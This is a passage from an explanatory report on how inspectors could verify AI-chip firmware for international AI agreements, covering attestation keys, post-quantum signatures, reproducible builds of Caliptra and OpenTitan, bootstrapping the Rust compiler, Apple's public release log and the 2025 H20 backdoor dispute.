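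The chip's secret number can also leak before the chip leaves the factory. CHIPS Alliance allows the chip to generate the number, outside equipment to supply it, or the chip to combine numbers from both. If outside equipment supplies the whole number, the factory could keep a copy and derive the chip's identity keys from it. An inspector should prefer a number that the chip at least partly generated, though this assumes that nobody can predict the output of the chip's random number generator.

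The owner of a chip with Caliptra can have up to 32 bytes of extra random data added to its fuses when the chip arrives. The chip then derives a second identity from this data and the factory's secret number, so a thief who copied only the factory's number can't imitate that identity. This protects a company against its suppliers but does much less for an inspector, because the chip's owner is the host, whom the inspector suspects.

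### The signature algorithms

The signature is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public key, which anyone can read in the certificate. Someone who could do so could forge reports without touching a chip. If they could also work out the private key used to sign firmware, they could defeat secure boot.

This risk became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but stated that the findings do not affect the US standards agency NIST's standards for post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Three days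 earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies also signed, backed US government guidance to switch to those standards as soon as possible.

It is not public whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA, the older algorithm that many roots of trust use for signatures. This uncertainty is a problem for agreements between states. The companies reported their findings to the US government, so another state may suspect that the United States can forge ECDSA signatures, and it has no way to rule this out.

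Caliptra 2.1 already supports post-quantum signatures. Each certificate has two signatures, one made with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA-87, a NIST standard. For firmware, the boot code requires a valid ECDSA signature and a second signature using either ML-DSA-87 or LMS, an older hash-based method. If the verifier checks both signatures, a forger would have to break both algorithms.

The H100 signs its reports with ECDSA. Its identity key is permanently fixed in the silicon, so moving existing chips to a post-quantum identity would be difficult at best. An agreement meant to last for years would do better to rely on chips that support both ECDSA and post-quantum signatures from the start.

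Old reports are less of a worry, because a signature that an inspector checked before anyone could forge it remains good evidence. This differs from encryption, where an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them once the encryption is broken.

### Physical access

In 2025, researchers with physical access extracted attestation keys from several processor makers' systems, and the makers replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. Cloud customers may find that answer acceptable, because a cloud company would risk its business by attacking its own machines. It is much less acceptable to an inspector, because the host owns the building, employs the technicians and may have years to work on the chips.

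The published designs exclude similar kinds of physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur count basic physical attacks among the threats that NVIDIA's chips should withstand, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". CHIPS Alliance covers attacks from outside the chip's package and excludes those that open it. It wants the fuses protected well enough that reading the secret number destroys the chip, reasoning that an attacker would then have to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain to use the number. But a host with thousands of GPUs could destroy one to read its number and put a device that imitates it in the same rack, without going through the supply chain.

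Scher and Thiergart point out that a host with a chip's private key could fake the chip's location, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only if someone discovers the leak.

The number of chips gives the inspector some protection. If the inspector lists every chip and challenges them all at once, a host that wants to hide altered firmware on 1,000 GPUs needs 1,000 private keys. If each extraction takes a skilled team a day and ruins the chip, the host needs almost three years of work and 1,000 spare GPUs that are on the inspector's list. An easy method that leaves the chip intact would remove most of this protection, and a stolen certificate key would remove all of it. Inspectors could also put seals and cameras on the servers, or visit more often. Scher and Thiergart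 argue that such access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

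## Checking AI chip firmware against its source code and compiler

An attestation gives the inspector a list of firmware hashes. To find out what the hashed firmware does, the inspector has to read its source code, rebuild it, check the compiler, and confirm that the chip contains the result, as with the yes-or-no detector's program. How many of these checks the inspector can complete depends mainly on what the manufacturer has published.

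### Three designs compared

Caliptra's source code is public, and so is the source code of OpenTitan, a design for a separate security chip. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) calls OpenTitan the first open-source chip project to reach commercial availability. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver that runs on a server's main processor, but not the source code of most firmware inside the GPU.

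| | Caliptra | OpenTitan | NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code | Hardware and firmware; hardware version 2.1 came out in October 2025 | Hardware and firmware; production of chips began in 2025 | The driver only, since 2022 |
| Size | Up to 96 kB of boot code in version 2, plus two pieces of firmware | 32 kB of boot code, plus later stages | Tens of megabytes for the GPU System Processor alone |
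| Language | Mostly Rust | Boot code in C, with some assembly language | C and SPARK, as far as NVIDIA has disclosed |
| Outside review | A paid audit in 2023 | Anyone can read the code and report flaws | Researchers have studied parts without the source code |
| Rebuilding to a published hash | Possible in principle, with a table of hashes since April 2026 | The project calls its build reproducible | Not possible for outsiders |
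| Compiler | rustc, the standard Rust compiler | Clang | Not published |
| Checking that compiler | Possible through mrustc, with a lot of work | Possible with DDC or bootstrapping | Needs NVIDIA's help |

OpenTitan's boot code is the easiest of these to check because it is small and, as the *ROM* directory shows, written in C and assembly. Zakaria's bootstrap chain, which starts from a 357-byte seed, already reaches a current version of Clang. The evidence that outsiders can rebuild identical firmware is weaker. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises a "reproducible developer experience", but an inspector needs a list of hashes that outsiders have matched by building the code themselves.

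Caliptra matters more for AI agreements because CHIPS Alliance lists data-centre GPUs among its target chips. NVIDIA is also one of the four founding companies that decide the project's major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to a CHIPS Alliance presentation (2025). However, the H100 attests with NVIDIA's own closed firmware.

### What an audit of Caliptra found

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that Microsoft commissioned from NCC Group. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot code and both pieces of firmware. NCC Group counted 26 vulnerabilities, and the developers had fixed them all by 13 October 2023.

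The most worrying flaw for an inspector was in the boot code. Caliptra shares a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip. A malicious chip could interfere with that circuit so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but ran a different one. An attestation might then have described firmware that was not running.

Rust prevents most memory errors, such as the one caused by the overlong log message in Lemaur's contest entry. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which firmware needs in order to control hardware directly. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, and the consultants didn't have time to review them all, so they concentrated on those that an outside attacker could reach. That is a reasonable way to look for accidental errors, but a host or manufacturer who wanted to hide a switch would put it where reviewers were less likely to look.

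Reviewers also have to read the source code of the tools that rewrite the firmware's source code during the build. One of Caliptra's tools adds random delays and counter checks around chosen functions to protect them against attackers who disturb the chip's power supply. This added code doesn't appear in the functions as the programmers wrote them. A corrupt tool could add a backdoor in the same way, as a corrupt compiler could, although the backdoor would at least be visible in the tool's own source code.

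A clean audit in 2023 provides little assurance about later versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in Caliptra's firmware versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0. During an update without a restart, an attacker could bypass Caliptra's check on the firmware of a neighbouring control processor. Another entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-11835*, describes a flaw in the boot code of versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1, which an attacker could exploit only after gaining control of the same neighbouring processor. Nobody can correct the boot code in existing chips, and an inspector who rebuilt it from source would get a perfect match despite the flaw.

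### From a Caliptra release to an attestation

In April 2026, the Caliptra developer swenson added tables that list every official release with its hashes (*Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py*, 2026). An inspector could use them to check version 2.1 of the firmware as follows.

1. Find the versions that belong together. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* pairs hardware 2.1 with boot code 2.1 and firmware 2.1.
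2. Look up the firmware in the tables. Each row gives the commit, which identifies one exact state of the source code, and a SHA-384 hash for each of the two pieces of firmware.
3. Download the source code at that commit, with its version history, because the build writes the commit's identifier into the firmware package.
4. Install the version of Rust that the developers used, and build the firmware.
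5. Hash each piece and compare the results with the tables. The hash of the whole package would be no use here, since the package also contains keys and signatures that differ between manufacturers.
6. Request an attestation from the chip, and compare the hash of the first piece with the one from the rebuild.

The hash from the fifth step enters the attestation through the record that the boot code keeps. CHIPS Alliance gives the order of the calculation, in which H is SHA-384 and the record starts at zero:

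r₁ = H(0, settings)

r₂ = H(r₁, manufacturer's public keys)

r₃ = H(r₂, owner's public keys)

r₄ = H(r₃, hash of the first piece of firmware)

The nine settings include whether debugging is on and which security version the fuses require. The boot code derives the next signing key from r₄. Because the record includes the public keys, chips from two manufacturers have different values of r₄ even if they run identical firmware. The inspector therefore has to calculate the expected value for each manufacturer and owner rather than look it up.

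To fix the Rust version in the fourth step, an inspector needs the exact version, although a developer may not. An older copy of the build instructions, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Firmware/Software*, requires only "a recent Rust toolchain" and gives 1.70 as the version used in the project's own tests.

Otherwise Rust is a fairly good language for this purpose. In *Reproducible esp32c3 firmware with Rust, repro-env and Arch Linux*, an experiment on a cheap microcontroller that Reproducible Builds shared on its mailing list in 2023, the only obstacles to identical builds were the build timestamp and a description of the source code's version that one component always included.

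The tables don't show that anyone has repeated the builds, because swenson's tool by default downloads the finished files and reads the hashes from them. For boot code, it also recalculates a SHA-256 hash stored inside the file. This would catch a damaged download but not a compromised build machine, which would have stored the correct hash of its compromised output. Boot code 1.0.3 is the exception because there was no finished file to download. The tool can build that version from source, which makes 1.0.3 the best version for an inspector to start with.

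Caliptra's build tool reverses the order of the data within each word before it calculates the stored SHA-256 hash of the boot code, so a standard hashing program produces a different hash even if the file has not been tampered with. The tables also give a SHA-384 hash of the whole file, which avoids this problem.

Published instructions can also be wrong. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE ROM Release 2024-04-08* (2024) covers boot code for a comparable security component from the chip designer Arm. The original instructions put one part of the file 4,096 bytes too early, and some files that people had already received contained the mistake. The error was easy to notice because those files do not boot, but two inspectors who followed the same wrong instructions would still have got matching hashes.

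### Rust and mrustc

The standard Rust compiler, rustc, is written in Rust. Its first version, which Graydon Hoare wrote in OCaml, became obsolete in 2011, when rustc first compiled itself. A new version now appears every six weeks, and developers normally build it with the previous one. Version 1.70 needs 1.69, which needs 1.68, and so on. A trusting-trust attack at any point in this chain could have reached every later version.

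C compilers have a similar ancestry, but an inspector who distrusts GCC can choose among many other C compilers for DDC. There are far fewer Rust compilers to choose from. The language changes quickly, and an independent compiler must also support the features that rustc's own source code uses but that are not yet available to ordinary programmers.

John Hodge's mrustc is the main one that does. Hodge wrote it in C++, and it translates Rust into C, which GCC then compiles. It leaves out the borrow checker, the part of rustc that rejects programs that might misuse memory. The omission is harmless here because the borrow checker only decides whether to accept a program, and rustc's source code has already passed it.

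The inspector can therefore build rustc without any existing Rust executable:

1. Build GCC from a bootstrap seed.
2. Compile mrustc with GCC.
3. Use mrustc and GCC to build a version of rustc that mrustc supports, such as 1.54.
4. Use rustc 1.54 to build 1.55, and continue one version at a time.

Getting from rustc 1.54 to 1.70 takes 16 more builds, or less than a day of computing at an hour each. The Guix developers have built their Rust compiler from mrustc since 2018. The inspector also has to build LLVM, a very large C++ program that generates rustc's machine code.

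The shorter form of DDC is enough to test Caliptra. The inspector compiles Caliptra with the rustc that came from mrustc and compares the hash of the result with the published hash. The inspector doesn't need to show that this rustc is identical to the official download.

Two details could cause a false alarm. Official Rust downloads include a prebuilt core library, and parts of it end up in the firmware, so the inspector has to build that library with the same settings. The compiler also mixes its version label into the internal names of functions, which can change their order in the executable. A self-built rustc should therefore carry exactly the same label as the official one.

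The weak point is the reliance on mrustc, which is largely one person's work. Its source code is public, but a second independent Rust compiler would still be worth having. Judging by the AI-written C compiler, a state could probably commission one cheaply, though it would have to support rustc's unusual features.

### The boot code in the chip

All of this work concerns files on the inspector's computer. The chip's boot code is part of the silicon's physical pattern, and Caliptra's record does not include a hash of it.

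OpenTitan's *ROM Controller Technical Specification* describes a separate circuit that hashes the boot code whenever the chip starts and compares the result with an expected hash, stored in the last eight words of the same memory as the boot code. This detects changes made after manufacture, but a manufacturer who replaced the boot code could also replace the expected hash.

Caliptra's releases include boot code with and without log messages, as well as a "fake ROM" for simulations. The fake ROM skips the firmware signature check unless a tester turns the check back on, and it provides a ready-made set of certificates. It has legitimate uses in development, but an inspector would want to know that no production chip contains it.

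Without opening a chip, an inspector has to accept the manufacturer's word on several points:

- The boot code in the silicon is the agreed version.
- The circuits that run it, hash the firmware and read the fuses follow the published design.
- The manufacturer has certified only keys that belong to such chips.
- The rest of the chip sends Caliptra true measurements of its own firmware, unless Caliptra has checked that firmware itself.

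CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to use its Caliptra code unmodified, and Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that a product must pass a trademark audit before its manufacturer can advertise it as containing Caliptra. The audit provides some third-party evidence, but the Caliptra specification doesn't cover the physical design or the work of fitting Caliptra into a chip. Each manufacturer also builds a secret key into the circuits to protect the fuses, so even a chip without a backdoor differs from the public design.

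The direct method is to take a chip apart layer by layer and read the boot code under an electron microscope. Boot code of 96 kB contains 786,432 bits. This destroys the chip, but a few samples can represent many chips, because every chip made with the same set of masks (the stencils for the silicon) has the same boot code. To give altered boot code only to the host's chips, a manufacturer would need to change at least one mask, which is expensive and involves many people.

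An easier attack would leave the boot code alone and add a small circuit that replaces a few instructions if a certain fuse has been blown. Reading the boot code would not reveal the circuit, so the inspector would have to compare the chip's circuits with its design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the open research problems, describing it as checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its hardware.

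### Apple's public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows what evidence a company can offer about its software without publishing most of the source code. Apple announced the service in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Users send private data to Apple's servers, so Apple wanted to give them evidence of which software those servers run.

Apple records the hash of every production release in an append-only public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in the log. Apple promised to publish each release's executables within 90 days of logging it, and supplies tools for running them on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

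Logs like this usually rely on a tree of hashes. With four releases, A, B, C and D, the top of the tree is:

top = H(H(A, B), H(C, D))

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D's hash and the combined hash of A and B, which anyone can use with C's hash to recalculate the top hash. In a log of about 1,000 releases, the proof takes ten hashes. If the operator shows one user a different log from the one everyone else sees, the top hashes will differ, and users can discover this by comparing them.

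The log makes it risky for Apple to prepare a special version for one target, because an iPhone would not use that version unless Apple had published it in the log. For an AI agreement, both states could keep copies of a chip manufacturer's log and compare the top hashes every day.

Publishing the executables also lets researchers examine them with disassemblers, AI models and the other methods for checking machine code. Apple includes the code that starts the servers and the firmware of their security processor in readable form, which it had not done for its other products.

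But outsiders cannot rebuild the software, because Apple has released the source code of only a few components. They cannot check Apple's compiler with DDC either. If the compiler inserted a backdoor into every release, the backdoored releases would be in the log, and everyone would see the same ones. The 90-day allowance also means that a server may run a release for weeks before anyone outside Apple can study it, and an inspector should not accept that delay.

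Outsiders also have to rely largely on Apple's word about the hardware. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, and has an outside observer watch the process. This is more than most companies do, but a rival state would want to choose the observer itself.

### What proposals for AI agreements require

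Baker and colleagues want highly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection to be developed and then adopted in leading AI chips. They warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Another of their research problems is how to confirm which AI program a chip is running, given "verifiable system software". This assumes that most of the work of rebuilding firmware and checking compilers has already been done, and their summary list of research problems has no separate entry for compilers.

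Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected areas of AI chips to run only code that both sides have approved, for example when one state tests another's AI model. Both sides would have to approve the executable as well as the source code, so this proposal also depends on a joint rebuild and a checked compiler. Scher and Thiergart's summary of technologies that need an early start includes mutually trusted data centres and secure add-on processors, but not toolchains.

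The add-on processors come from a proposal by James Petrie and colleagues called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their 2025 report describes a separate processor that monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. They want the whole system to be open source and its rules to be easy to update. Open source code would let the two states run all the same checks as on the detector. They would have to repeat those checks for every new version, so they would need an automatic rebuild and a compiler that stays fixed for years.

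Open source code and a good compiler check are both quick to specify in an agreement, which could require a public commit, a complete copy of the toolchain, matching rebuilds by both sides, and diverse double-compiling (DDC) with a compiler that each side chooses. These requirements would cost little compared with a data centre, but they have to be in place before the manufacturer fixes the boot code in silicon.

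For chips already in use, a separate device looks more practical. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, some of which would work with existing chips. Both sides could vet the taps, which intercept data passing between AI chips. A tap's firmware could be small and public, like the yes-or-no detector's. Tens of megabytes of NVIDIA firmware would stay closed, but the inspector would rely less on the GPU's reports about itself. Baker and colleagues caution that analyzing the intercepted data still needs research.

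### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 China, as a buyer of AI chips, faced much the same problem as an inspector. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported AI chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

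NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a later statement on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers. The Chinese regulator's notice had included no technical evidence for the allegation, and outsiders could not test NVIDIA's denial from its statement.

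China was in a better position than most inspectors. It could buy chips through many channels, take them apart, and run them on isolated networks for as long as it liked. It could also have found a crude backdoor, such as a GPU that sent out messages. But it did not have the firmware's source code, and NVIDIA holds the keys that sign updates. No amount of ordinary testing could rule out a shutdown command protected by a secret code.

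Later events did not settle the technical question. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA chip made for China. In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The same month, NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their GPUs are, and said it would publish the source code of the part that customers install. Customers can check that program but not the firmware it runs on.

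It is hard to know how much of the dispute was about security, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. An accusation that nobody can disprove is useful in a trade dispute, which gives manufacturers a reason to make their firmware verifiable. With public source code and rebuilds that matched the shipped firmware, NVIDIA could have answered the questions about firmware, and only the silicon would have remained in dispute.

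### The case for closed firmware

Manufacturers have serious reasons to keep firmware source code secret. A GPU's firmware contains years of work on managing power, memory and scheduling, which competitors would like to copy. It may also contain code that a supplier has licensed under its own conditions. Publishing the source would also help attackers, who can usually find flaws more easily in source code than in machine code. An attacker needs only one flaw, and some customers take months to install an update.

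The second reason is weaker against states, which can reverse-engineer the firmware or steal the source code. Secrecy therefore mainly holds back honest reviewers and less capable attackers. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from NVIDIA, including source code. AI models are also getting better at finding flaws in executables, which reduces the advantage of having the source code. But for a while after publication, flaws come to light faster than customers can fix them, so a manufacturer might reasonably ask for a private review first.

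The trade-secret argument is stronger, but it applies mostly to firmware that does the chip's main work. The boot code and attestation firmware are smaller and do much the same job in every company's chips, which is why four large competitors share the design of Caliptra. A manufacturer could publish the boot and attestation code, keep the other firmware closed, and have the published code measure the closed firmware. The inspector would then know which closed firmware was running, but not whether it contained a hidden switch.

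An agreed third party could review the closed part. Britain offers a precedent. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff could examine the source code of its telecommunications equipment, overseen in later years by a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. One reason was that the centre, despite years of access to the source code, had no reproducible build and so could not show that the code it had examined matched the executables in British networks.

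A review for an AI agreement should therefore include the build from the start. The manufacturer could bring the source code to a room with no network connection, where reviewers from both states, or from a laboratory that both accept, would read it with the help of AI models running on local computers. The reviewers would rebuild the firmware there with a compiler that each side had checked, and take away only the firmware's hash. Anyone could compare that hash with the manufacturer's published reference value and with the chips' attestations. The manufacturer would still have to trust the reviewers not to remember too much of the source code, and would have to invite them back for every update.
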